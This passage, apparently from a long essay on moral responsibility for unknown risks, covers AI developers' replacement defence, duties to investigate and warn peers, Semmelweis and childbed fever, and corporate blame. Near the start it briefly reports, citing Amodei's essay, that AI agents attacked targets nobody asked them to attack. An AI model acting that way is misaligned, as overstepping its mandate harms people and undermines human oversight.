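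The claim that somebody worse would take over is also weaker for a leading company than for an ordinary employee. Amodei is particularly worried about authoritarian states, and he insists, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay on the September proposal, argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten their lead. If he is right and either company stopped, the race would probably slow for a while, and the other would have less reason to hurry.

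Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That is the wrong test for a replacement defence. Ada would be making the same mistake if she promised to resign on deciding that no test could be made safe, when by the figures she should leave once the firm passes 500 runs. A developer who relies on the defence should be able to say how much acceleration would outweigh the good the company does, and who outside the company would judge whether it had reached that point. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had a clearer test. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he left when he learned that it wouldn't.

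To his credit, Amodei has changed his mind about the pace. In his September essay, he argues that companies must slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because AI agents recently attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies and governments. The three engineers ought to have this same conversation. The essay also weakens any claim that companies can't change the race and can only adapt to it. Alberto reports that some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market launch. Its argument could be sound even if they were right, but a company preparing to sell shares isn't the best judge of whether its own existence makes the world safer.

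So the defence seems strongest for someone whose work mainly reduces the danger, who would be hard to replace with anyone as careful, and who could leave without serious loss if the facts changed. It is much weaker for a gifted engineer who makes the models more capable and says she would do it more responsibly than someone else would. A company's founders have the hardest case to make, because nobody was about to found the same company in their place. They have to show that adding a competitor made the whole field safer.

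Some of the fiercest critics want society to treat work at these companies as shameful. Others who are just as afraid of AI would condemn the work but avoid calling the workers evil, because people rarely keep listening once they have been called that. Calhoun doubted there was much point in reproaching people who already know better. These developers know of the danger, but they argue for going ahead on the premise that others would do the same work just as fast. Telling them again that AI is dangerous doesn't answer this argument, so a critic has more chance of changing their minds by challenging the premise.

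### Does blaming the informed reward not looking?

If knowledge raises blame, a selfish practitioner may be safest learning as little as possible. An engineer who sees what happens to Ada may decide not to measure anything, and the firm's lawyers may advise her to keep her worries out of her emails.

Viscusi found some support for this concern in a study of mock jurors, "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (*Stanford Law Review*, 2000). Several hundred jury-eligible adults read about a car maker whose vehicles had a dangerous fault. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of fixing the fault with the value of the lives at stake. The mock jurors gave the company no credit for this analysis and tended to punish it more severely when it had done one. Awards against the company could even be larger when it had placed a higher value on a life, which ought to count in its favour.

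The study used written scenarios, so we can't infer from it exactly what a real jury would do after days of evidence. It is also unclear whether the mock jurors were upset that the company knew of the danger or that it put a price on people's lives. The two often go together, because a firm that measures a risk will usually work out what removing it would cost. Either way, a company lawyer who read the study would have reason to discourage written analysis.

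More recent evidence suggests that ignorance may not protect people as well as this advice assumes. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared human judgments with those of 12 language models, seven of them tested both with and without extended reasoning. Two patients need the same kidney, and one of them used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs, which can damage the kidneys. In one version, the patients knew of this risk when they chose how to live. In another, they didn't know but could easily have found out, and most people in their community knew. In the last, they had no easy way of finding out, and most of their community didn't know either. The three versions correspond roughly to Ada, Ben and Cy.

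The human answers, from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues, varied little between the three versions. On a 7-point scale, average ratings of the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure differed by at most 0.41 points, and ratings of whether missing out on the kidney was the patient's own fault differed by at most 0.61. Chan and colleagues reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. The models' average rating of responsibility, by contrast, was 5.07 when the patient knew of the risk and 2.08 when the patient had no access to the information. Their ratings of fault fell from 3.82 to 1.45.

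The models drew little distinction between patients who knew and patients who could easily have found out. Their verdicts therefore fit the view that Ada and Ben are about equally responsible and Cy much less so, while the human participants came close to treating all three alike. Neither pattern matches the ranking that most people would give the engineers. Hosseini and colleagues also tried versions in which a person or an AI system had wrongly told the patients that there was no risk. In both cases, the models treated these patients much like those with no access to the information.

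There are several reasons not to apply the human result directly to engineers. The study is about patients who harmed themselves, whereas professionals have duties to other people. Nearly everyone who takes such a survey also knows that smoking and heavy drinking harm health in other ways, so participants may have thought that a patient who didn't know about the kidneys still knew enough. The scenarios also varied both how easily the patient could find out and how many people around them knew at the same time, so if participants cared about only one of these, the study couldn't show which.

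The result also conflicts with the experiments by Kovacevic and colleagues, where having had no chance to find out did count in an agent's favour. But both sets of experiments suggest that ignorance does little to excuse someone who could easily have found out. Anyone who avoids learning about a danger to escape blame therefore risks being blamed anyway, at least if others discover that he had the chance to learn.

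The language models are closer to the view that someone who couldn't have known has a good excuse, but this doesn't make them better judges. The study averages over many models, and each tended to repeat the same answer, so its thousands of responses amount to far fewer independent opinions.

### A duty to investigate

Even if blaming engineers who know of a danger discourages people from looking for dangers, Ada still deserves the blame, because what she deserves depends on what she did and not on how blaming her affects other engineers. That effect does matter when we decide what to penalise and how heavily, and looking at a firm's accounts helps with those decisions.

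Suppose that a firm is about to run a procedure 200 times. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the procedure carries a 1 in 100 risk of injury per run, and that otherwise it is harmless. Finding out would cost $50,000, and switching to a safer procedure would cost $4 million. Courts make a firm pay $1 million for each injury if it didn't know of the danger, and $5 million if it did. If the firm doesn't investigate, it can expect to pay $200,000. If it investigates and finds a danger, it will switch, because carrying on would cost it an expected $10 million. Investigating therefore has an expected cost of $450,000, so the firm can expect to save money by staying ignorant.

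Going easier on firms that knew of the danger would remove their reason to switch without giving firms a reason to look for it. If firms that knew also paid only $1 million per injury, a firm that found the danger would carry on, since compensation of $2 million is cheaper than switching. Looking would then have an expected cost of $250,000, still more than staying ignorant.

It works much better to also charge the $5 million to firms that should have looked but didn't. Staying ignorant then has an expected cost of $1 million, compared with $450,000 for looking, and a firm that finds a danger will switch. Raising the penalty for avoidable ignorance closes the gap between the two penalties, which is what gave firms an incentive to stay ignorant.

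The corresponding rule for blame is that people shouldn't escape it by refusing to look. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) argues that developers whose civilian AI systems might end up in armed conflicts are responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. A person who throws a rock at somebody's head can't avoid responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. But developers can reduce their responsibility by making the harm less likely, such as by testing what their systems can do from several perspectives and monitoring how people use them.

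Testing alone can't reduce responsibility, because Ada tested, measured the risk accurately and then took it, which makes her position worse than if she had never measured it. Measuring the risk would count in her favour if she had been prepared to act on the result. Trusilo and Danks can accept this, since they require steps that lower the likelihood of the harm.

A duty to investigate can also lead firms to run tests designed to find nothing. A firm could make 20 trial runs of the fast procedure, see no injuries and declare the procedure safe. If the true risk is 1 in 100 per run, 20 runs have an 82 per cent chance of producing no injuries. The duty therefore has to include a standard for how small a risk the test must be able to detect, and this should depend on how bad the harm would be.

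A duty to investigate must also have limits, because nobody can investigate every conceivable danger. The considerations that determine whether ignorance is culpable can also determine those limits. Cy wouldn't have breached such a duty, but his firm might have, since a company that runs tests near the public has both the means and a reason to measure the risk.

### Protection for honest inquiry

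The other remedy is to make it less risky for practitioners to look for dangers. American evidence law already does something similar for repairs. If a firm fixes a danger after an accident, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops an injured person from using the repair to prove that the firm was negligent. This removes a reason to leave the danger in place. However, many courts hold that the rule doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repair, so a firm may still have a reason not to record why the repair was needed.

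Extending the protection to every internal study would go too far. Firms could send all their damaging findings through a protected channel and keep them from the people they injured, who often have no other way to prove what the firm knew. Ada's employer, for example, could legally keep her measurement secret.

Under a narrower rule, examining a risk, asking awkward questions or putting a price on a precaution wouldn't count as evidence of a firm's bad character, and a judge could tell jurors so. But if the firm went on exposing people to a danger that its study had revealed, the study would count fully against it. Viscusi's research with mock jurors suggests that such an instruction might be hard to follow, because people react strongly when they see a company weigh money against lives. Still, the judge would at least be asking jurors to assess the decision the company made, and some would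 probably be able to do so.

An engineer will often have an alarming first result that she doesn't yet trust. If she can suspend the test while she checks, she should, and nobody should blame her if the alarm turns out to be false. If she can't, the length of the check matters. Two days to repeat a measurement is reasonable for a risk of 1 in 100, but six months of further study while the runs continue every day looks like a way of avoiding the answer.

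Colleagues and managers can offer much of this protection without any change in the law. Suppose an engineer measures the risk after a year of using the fast procedure, finds the 1 in 100 figure and promptly reports it. She may have injured people during that year, and some may ask why she didn't check sooner. If she had no reason to check, she has Cy's excuse for what she did before the measurement and deserves credit for what she did afterwards. If the firm disciplines her, other engineers will learn not to measure the risk.

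## What must those who know of a danger tell their peers?

An engineer who reports a danger to her own firm may protect people near its site, but her report does nothing for people near other firms that use the same procedure. Several considerations suggest that she should also tell the engineers at those firms, though this isn't obvious, because they work for her competitors and she never agreed to look after safety there. These considerations differ in whom they apply to and how much they require.

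### Where the duty comes from

The simplest reason to tell peers about a danger is that anyone who can prevent serious harm with little effort or risk should do so. Suppose Cy's firm plans 200 runs of the fast procedure, which would seriously injure two people on average. If an email with that figure would make the firm switch, Ada can prevent those injuries with ten minutes' work. This reason applies to anyone who has the information, even a cleaner who saw the figure on a whiteboard. But it doesn't clearly require people to risk their jobs, or to spend a year persuading someone who ignored their first message.

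Ada's firm may object that the email would help its rivals. If the firm has already switched to the safer procedure, it bears a delay that its rivals avoid, so it gains when they switch too. If it still uses the fast procedure, the email would prove that it knew of the risk, but wanting to hide that knowledge hardly justifies silence.

Ada also belongs to a profession whose work outsiders can't check. In "Professional Virtue and Self-Regulation" (1988), the ethicist William F. May wrote that "the knowledge explosion is also an ignorance explosion", because few people, even other professionals, know what any given expert is doing. He concluded that a society that relies on experts needs people who behave well when nobody is watching.

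May's point concerns experts' own conduct, but it also applies to what they know about their colleagues' work. Whitbeck (2004) argues in *Investigating Professional Responsibility* that often only another surgeon can judge an operation, so society has to trust the profession to ensure the quality of its members' work. If only engineers can recognise a dangerous test, and those who do keep quiet, nobody does the checking the public relies on.

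This reason applies only to members of the profession, but it requires more of them. Whitbeck distinguishes obligations, which specify an act, from responsibilities, which require a person to achieve a result. If Ada has a responsibility for public safety, she hasn't met it by sending an email that she can see nobody has opened. She could reply that she promised only to do her own job well, not to supervise the whole field. That is a good reason not to make her inspect other firms, but it doesn't excuse her from passing on what she already knows.

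Ada would have a stronger duty if she had helped to spread the practice. Suppose she wrote the manual that taught Cy the fast procedure. He is then endangering strangers partly because of her, and she should correct the manual, much as a car maker recalls a model with faulty brakes. This is true even if she did not know of the danger when she wrote it. The duty covers only people who learned the procedure from her, directly or through others, but it can require her to go to the trouble of tracing them and to accept public embarrassment.

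### What professional codes require

Professional codes support some of this, though they deal more with employers and clients than with peers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a computing society, requires its members to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If their leaders don't act, members may need to blow the whistle. They must also fully disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". The 2018 code removed two limits on the reporting duty, which had applied only in the work environment and only to dangers that might cause serious damage.

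However, the section on reporting doesn't mention rival firms, and a member could take the appropriate parties to be her manager, her client and perhaps a regulator. ACM also tells members to follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. Someone who knows that an accepted practice is dangerous has such a reason, but her peers who don't know will keep following it and believe they are complying with the code. A rule that relies on accepted practice therefore works well only if members who find a danger in it tell the others.

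Whitbeck reports that American engineering codes once had provisions against criticising other engineers' work. Engineers came to see that these provisions kept the profession from policing itself, so they removed them or changed them to forbid only unfair criticism.

### How disclosure changes blame

Emailing Cy the figure is part of what Ada owes. She is still reckless if she starts another run herself, just as a driver who warns others about ice still has to slow down. If Cy doesn't answer the email, she may have to call him.

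The email also removes Cy's excuse, and if he understands the warning and carries on, he is reckless too. But Ada doesn't wrong him by telling him, because she gives him a chance to avoid injuring someone, and he would need the excuse only if he carried on.

A public announcement can go further than a warning to peers by also informing customers and regulators, who can then ask firms what they have done about the danger.

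### What a warning needs

A warning has these effects only if it is specific, reaches people who can change the practice, gives them reason to believe it, and includes a step they can take. A general notice to take care during tests doesn't identify a danger, so it doesn't remove anyone's excuse.

Suppose Ada writes to 1,000 engineers. Sixty per cent read her message, and 70 per cent of the readers realise that it concerns the procedure they use. Half of those believe her, and 80 per cent of the engineers who believe her have the authority and means to switch. Only 168 engineers will then switch.

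The other 832 aren't equally to blame. The 400 who never opened the message are more or less in Ben's position. The 180 who read it without recognising their own procedure may have a good excuse, particularly if Ada used her firm's internal name for it. The 210 who recognised it but didn't believe her are to blame if they dismissed a clear measurement that they could have repeated, but much less so if she gave a figure without explaining how she got it. The last 42 believed her but couldn't switch, so the most they could do was refuse to take part or press the people in charge.

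Ada is responsible for some of these failures. She can't make people read her warning, but she can describe the procedure in words that everyone in the field uses, attach her data and write to the heads of testing as well as to junior staff. If she is deliberately vague so that she can later say she warned everyone, she is hardly better than if she had kept quiet.

### Does Ada share the blame for the injury at Cy's firm?

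In the original example, no warning could have reached Cy, so Ada's silence made no difference to the passer-by at his firm. We can still criticise her for not trying to warn him if she could not have known that a warning would fail.

Now suppose that an email from Ada would have reached Cy and led him to switch procedures. Cy still has an excuse and is not to blame, because he couldn't have known of the danger unless she told him. Ada has no such excuse, because she could foresee that others who used the procedure would injure strangers, and she could have prevented some of those injuries in a few minutes. She is therefore to blame for the injury at his firm as well as the one at her own.

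Ada might object that she caused the injury at her own firm but only failed to prevent the one at his. Most people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and that seems right if we compare one run at each firm. But her silence can affect far more people than her own tests do. If 40 firms each make 200 runs a year, they injure about 80 people, only two of them at Ada's firm. If sharing her figure would have led a quarter of the other firms to switch, her silence leads to about 20 injuries a year, and keeping quiet may be the worse of her two faults.

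She would be less to blame if she had good reason to think the other firms already knew, or if she would have lost her job for speaking up. Even then, she might have been able to send the figure anonymously.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives in the second. Many mothers died of childbed fever, an infection that usually set in within three days of birth, and women begged not to go to the first clinic because so many died there. The difference in death rates was fairly new. From 1833 to 1840, when both clinics trained medical students and midwives, the rates were 6.5 per cent in the first and 5.6 per cent in the second.

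Ignaz Semmelweis became assistant to Johann Klein, the head of the first clinic, in 1846. He looked for the reason the clinic was deadlier and ruled out overcrowding, the climate and the position in which women gave birth. In 1847, his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a scalpel wounded him during an autopsy, with symptoms like those of the mothers. Unlike the midwives, the doctors did autopsies, and Semmelweis inferred that they were carrying particles from corpses to the women they examined. In mid-May, he made doctors and students in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they touched a patient.

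The table shows the death rates from Semmelweis's figures. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025) gives nearly the same rates for 1846 to 1848.

| Period | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1854 | 9.1% | 6.2% |

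If the first clinic had matched the second clinic's death rate in 1846, about 350 fewer mothers would have died. Semmelweis's *Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861, English translation 1983) gives the first clinic's rate that year as five times the second's, but the ratio calculated from his own totals is about four.

The monthly figures are more dramatic but less reliable as evidence. In the first clinic, 18.3 per cent of mothers died in April 1847 and 2.2 per cent in June. But the rate had been below 4 per cent in each of the three months before April, and Semmelweis had just returned to the clinic in late March and was spending his mornings dissecting corpses. The clinic also had good months before any washing, such as July 1843, when one of 191 mothers died.

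The figures for 1848 are more convincing because they cover a full year of washing. Newborn deaths also fell. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, calculate that 7.6 per cent of newborns died in the first clinic and 3.8 per cent in the second from 1841 to 1846, compared with 4.2 and 3.2 per cent in 1848.

### How the news spread, and why many doctors rejected it

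Semmelweis had what he called an "innate aversion" to writing, so other people announced his discovery. He and his students wrote to the directors of several maternity clinics. His friend Ferdinand von Hebra, who edited a medical journal, reported it there in December 1847 and April 1848. When the Vienna Medical Society invited Semmelweis to present his findings in 1849, he let his colleague Josef Skoda speak for him. He lectured on them himself in 1850, but according to Ravel and colleagues he published nothing of his own until 1858. His book followed in 1861.

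*Ignaz Semmelweis*, an article about the harassment he suffered, explains that the friends who reported his theory mentioned only corpses as a source of infection, although living patients could also be one. A doctor who did no autopsies could conclude that the warning did not apply to him. Semmelweis later objected strongly to the phrase "cadaveric infection" in an open letter, which Sinclair (1909) quotes in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*. But he had let others describe his theory for years, so the misunderstanding was partly his own fault.

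Doctors had several reasons for rejecting the theory, some better than others. Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis at the clinic, blamed bad air, and Ede Flórián Birly, the professor of obstetrics in Pest, blamed the bowels. The American obstetrician Charles Meigs asked why a contagion would kill new mothers and spare everyone else. Kolletschka's death was a fairly good answer to that, but Semmelweis couldn't explain how the particles caused the disease, because germ theory was not yet established. Ravel and colleagues add that doctors disliked hearing that they had been infecting their patients. They also accuse two critics, Scanzoni and Seyfert, of manipulating mortality data to discredit the washing.

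Semmelweis also claimed more than he needed to, holding that decaying organic matter caused every case of childbed fever. According to *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, those who understood this claim rejected it, while others overlooked it and thought they agreed with him because they accepted the washing. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* also reports that many doctors who rejected his reasoning adopted his procedure. This helps explain why, as Sinclair reports, Semmelweis could name only two supporters in 1862, even though many more doctors were washing their hands in chlorine.

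The first clinic's death rate was back at 9.1 per cent by 1854, although its staff were still supposed to wash their hands. Semmelweis suspected that Braun and his brother Gustav, who later worked there too, had encouraged students to ignore the instructions. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the second clinic's rate rose as well.

### Who was to blame, before and after the news?

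Before the spring of 1847, Semmelweis was in much the same position as Cy. He had probably infected more patients than most doctors, because he dissected so many corpses, and he later wrote that only God knew how many women had died early because of him. He had caused those deaths but wasn't to blame for them. Once he understood the danger, he changed his own practice at once and made his staff do the same.

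Semmelweis deserves some blame for how slowly and inaccurately the news spread afterwards. He had the best evidence, and he had taught students the old way of working, so he had a particular duty to correct it. Klein's refusal to extend his post in 1849 and the hostility of many colleagues explain some of his silence, but they hardly excuse about ten years of it.

Klein is harder to judge. Before 1847 he couldn't have known what was causing the deaths, but he must have known for years that mothers were safer in the second clinic next door. He could have sent more women there, or let students examine fewer of them, without knowing why this would help. Students would have missed some training, but between 1841 and 1846 about 1,200 more mothers died in the first clinic than would have died at the second clinic's rate. So even before the discovery, his excuse was weaker than Cy's. After the discovery,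 he had the results from his own wards and still denied that doctors' hands could carry the disease, which is much harder to forgive.

Gustav Adolf Michaelis ran the maternity hospital in Kiel. *I. Ph. Semmelweis und die deutsche Gynäkologie* quotes a letter sent to him on 21 December 1847 by his student Hermann Schwartz, who was taking a course at the first clinic in Vienna. Before the news reached him, Michaelis had no way of knowing that he was infecting his patients. Afterwards, he did all that anyone could have asked of him and became one of the first obstetricians to make chlorine washing compulsory. But he now knew that careless hygiene had killed women in childbirth, including a niece he loved. He blamed himself, became severely depressed and took his own life in August 1848.

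Like Williams's lorry driver, Michaelis had reason to feel terrible about what he had done, but not to think that he deserved blame. His case also shows how hard it can be to accept a warning, because doing so may mean accepting that you have already hurt someone. A person who can't bear to believe this has a strong motive to reject the evidence. Those who give warnings should therefore make clear that people who couldn't have known are not to blame for the harm they caused. Semmelweis did nearly the opposite in his later open letters, where he called some leading obstetricians murderers.

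That accusation of murder was unfair even to those who ignored Semmelweis, because they neither meant to kill their patients nor knew that they were doing so. Many of them still deserved some blame. In 1848, an obstetrician in another country might have heard only a garbled report, which gave him a partial excuse. By 1861, he could read the book and look at the figures. He could reasonably doubt that one cause explained every case, but that was no reason not to try the washing. Suppose he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it would cut his ward's death rate from 11.4 to 1.3 per cent. With 1,000 births a year, he could expect it to save about ten mothers a year, using only some chlorine solution and a few minutes a day. Refusing was at least negligent, and it was reckless if he suspected that Semmelweis might be right.

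Semmelweis made a better argument in the letter that Sinclair quotes. He wrote that doctors before William Harvey caused no deaths by not knowing that the blood circulates, but that "professional ignorance of puerperal fever is not devoid of danger".

### Uncertain findings and false alarms

It is hard to know when to announce an uncertain finding. Waiting for a full account of the Vienna findings left mothers elsewhere in danger, while the early, incomplete reports were easy for critics to attack. Semmelweis could have avoided much of this by writing in 1848 that deaths fell by almost nine-tenths when doctors washed in chlorine, and that he wasn't yet sure why. Other hospitals could then have tested the washing without accepting his theory. Ada can likewise send out a preliminary figure, say how uncertain it is and ask other engineers to repeat the measurement. The ACM rule fits this approach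 because it covers signs of risk without requiring proof, although members must assess the situation carefully before they report.

ACM also warns that careless or misguided reports can do harm. One danger is that people stop listening. Suppose 100 people will be injured if nobody acts on a sound warning, and the warning normally prevents 80 of these injuries. After a false alarm, fewer engineers pay attention, and the next sound warning prevents only 70. If a new warning has a probability p of being right, sending it prevents 80p injuries on average but leads to an average of 10(1 − p) more injuries later. It is worth sending if p is greater than one in nine. The threshold would be higher if false alarms did lasting damage or led firms to stop work for months, but engineers shouldn't wait until they are certain.

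False alarms can also hurt the people accused. Whitbeck quotes an Australian engineering code that forbids members from injuring other people's reputations "maliciously" or "carelessly". Ada can avoid most of this problem by naming the procedure but not the firms that use it.

### Confidentiality and misuse

Engineers often learn of dangers from confidential work. Under the ACM's code of ethics, members should protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. Since the code also requires members to avoid harm, this exception could cover many dangerous practices. But even then, members may disclose the information only to "appropriate authorities". An engineer who follows this rule may tell a regulator, but the engineer's peers will hear of the danger only if the regulator passes it on.

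This seems too cautious where strangers' safety is at stake and the authorities are slow. Ada can usually warn her peers without revealing anything that her firm has a good reason to protect. They need to know that the fast procedure injures someone about once in 100 runs and that a safer one exists, but they don't need her firm's designs or its customers' names. If the firm says that the figure is confidential, she should first try to change its mind, as ACM advises members to do with rules they consider unethical. If that fails, the firm's wish for secrecy is a weak reason to leave people in danger, because the people outside the fence never agreed to it. She may still face dismissal or a lawsuit, and these risks limit how much we can blame her for keeping quiet.

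The case for secrecy is stronger when the information would help somebody cause harm on purpose. An engineer who finds that a radio signal opens a type of gas valve used in factories should tell the manufacturer and the factories first, as people who find software flaws often do, rather than describe the signal at a conference. The factories need to know which valves are affected and how to disconnect the receiver, but most don't need to know the signal. If they can't protect themselves without it, she has to weigh how many factories would use the information against how likely it is to reach someone who would misuse it. Ada's figure doesn't raise this problem, because it would be little help to anyone who wanted to hurt people.

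## Who is to blame when knowledge is scattered within an organisation or across a field?

In many firms, nobody could describe the whole danger in one email as Ada could, because different people know different parts of it. Suppose a fourth firm uses the fast procedure. Over the past year, the guard at its gate has logged four injuries to passers-by, which he blames on people standing too close to the fence. The test department knows that it made 400 runs, but it never hears from the guard. Four injuries in 400 runs is the same 1 in 100 rate that Ada measured, but nobody has put the two numbers together. When a fifth passer-by gets hurt, the guard, the engineers and the managers may all have a fair excuse.

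The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2014) explains in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. One response is to blame the organisation itself.

### Can a firm itself be to blame?

Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that firms have intentions and can deserve blame for them. Every firm has what he called an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the firm's own. If a board follows those rules and votes to close a factory, the firm has closed it for the firm's reasons. These may differ from the reasons individual directors had for their votes, such as pleasing the chairman.

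Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be held responsible only if it faces a choice in which something is morally at stake, can judge what is at stake, and can act on that judgment. They think a well-organised firm meets all three conditions. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are agents we can converse with, in the sense that they make claims and commitments through their spokespeople and can stand by them, and that any such agent is fit to be held responsible.

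Pettit uses his best-known example to argue that a firm's judgment is more than a summary of what its members think. Three employees who own a firm together are deciding whether to give up a pay rise so the firm can buy a device that protects people from electrocution. They agree that the firm should buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay would be bearable.

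| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Should the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three employees oppose buying the device, yet a majority accepts each of the premises that together require it. The firm's decision therefore depends on whether the employees vote on the conclusion or on the premises, two procedures that Pettit contrasts in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. They unanimously reject the device if they vote on the conclusion, but if they vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, the firm buys a device that none of them wanted. List and Pettit infer that a group that wants consistent judgments must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, and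 that in this sense it has a mind of its own.

Now suppose the minutes record a majority for each premise, the employees vote the device down anyway, and a visiting electrician dies. Employee A doubted the device, B doubted the danger and C thought the cost was too high. If each mistake was reasonable, each employee has an excuse. But the firm had found the danger serious, the device effective and the cost bearable, and it did nothing. We would call a person who did that reckless, although none of the employees was.

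The choice of procedure can matter a great deal to the electrician. Suppose the device is worth buying, and each employee has an 80 per cent chance of judging each premise correctly, independently of the others. A vote on the conclusion then leads the firm to buy the device about 52 per cent of the time. Voting on the premises raises this to 72 per cent, because the majority corrects individual mistakes one premise at a time. If one of the premises is false, voting on the premises also raises the chance of a pointless purchase, from about 4 per cent to 8 per cent. That increase seems acceptable when the alternative is a death.

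### The objection that only people can deserve blame

Manuel Velasquez and other critics reply that a firm acts only through people. They think we should blame whoever intended the harm or carelessly allowed it, and call it an accident if nobody did. A firm also can't feel remorse, which matters if the aim of blame is remorse, as Fricker thinks.

Marion Smiley defends corporate blame in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, though she grants the critics that groups cannot act or intend in the sense that the usual idea of moral responsibility requires. She replies that this idea is distinctly Kantian and that another may suit groups better. Neil Levy, who would excuse most individuals who act in ignorance, goes further in *Socializing Responsibility* (2018). He thinks we should look for agency wherever it occurs instead of assuming that only individuals have it. People who each respond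 to a small part of the information may together respond sensibly to reasons that none of them grasps, and in that case he thinks we should hold the group to account as the agent.

The case for blaming the firm itself has some force, whatever kind of thing a firm is. A firm has none of the feelings about passers-by that blame responds to on Strawson's account, but its rules give their safety a certain weight. If it pays bonuses for early completion and none for reporting injuries, that weight is low, and it may stay low after every manager who wrote the rules has retired. It would be unfair to blame the present staff for this, but blaming nobody would leave out the low weight the rules gave to safety, which is the most important fact about how the injuries happened.

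A more practical worry is that punishing a firm hurts people who did nothing wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* reports Joel Feinberg's view that punishing a whole group for the faults of a few punishes the others vicariously, which conflicts with the ideal that people answer for their own faults. A large fine may lead a firm to lay off its cleaners, for example. But losing a job because your employer did wrong is different from being blamed for the wrong, and the cleaners would also suffer if the firm went bankrupt through bad luck.

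Thompson accepts holding organisations responsible but objects to holding *only* them responsible, because then their members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. In the case of Pettit's firm, we would also want to know whether C had looked at the accounts before deciding that the loss was unbearable.

### What does a firm know?

The firm with the guard and the log is harder to judge than Pettit's because it never considered the danger. Whether it was reckless or merely negligent depends on whether it *knew* the injury rate when one department had the number of injuries and another had the number of runs.

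American judges have had to decide a similar question. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from a branch of the Bank of New England. Each time he handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Federal rules required the bank to report cash withdrawals above that sum, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

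In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit rejected a bank's appeal against its conviction. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work. If one employee knew one part of a reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for having a poor communications network. The court reasoned that corporations divide their knowledge into compartments, so they can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all of it.

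The ruling is narrower than it sounds because the jury also had to find that the failure to report was wilful, meaning either that an employee had deliberately failed to file or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. There was also evidence that some employees knew all the relevant facts. One teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Even so, only the bank was found guilty, while McDonough, Murphy and another head teller went free.

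In 1997, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein used this evidence to argue that courts which claim to add up employees' knowledge are really punishing something else, such as deliberate blindness. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government pool what innocent employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

The critics seem to be right about what a firm knows. Someone with two numbers in different drawers doesn't know their ratio until he compares them, and the same is true of a firm. But adding up employees' knowledge is a good way to find out what a firm *could easily have known*. Our fourth firm had both numbers on its premises, and a manager with a telephone could have combined them in five minutes. Like Ben, the firm is negligent, and it is reckless only if it suspected what the ratio would be or kept the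 numbers apart on purpose.

The bank's objection therefore describes a real fault. A poor communications network may not justify a conviction for wilful crime, but a firm that runs dangerous tests with no way of linking injuries to test runs has failed in a duty to people outside its site. Martinez (2020), in *Complex Compliance Investigations*, argues that complex firms should improve their routines for communicating and analysing information about possible misconduct, as well as designing good compliance programmes. The criminal law is badly placed to make them do this because it mostly attributes the offences of particular employees to their employer. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* (2021) argues that this approach misses cases where the fault lies in the organisation.

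### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but they stiffened in the cold, and the morning was unusually cold.

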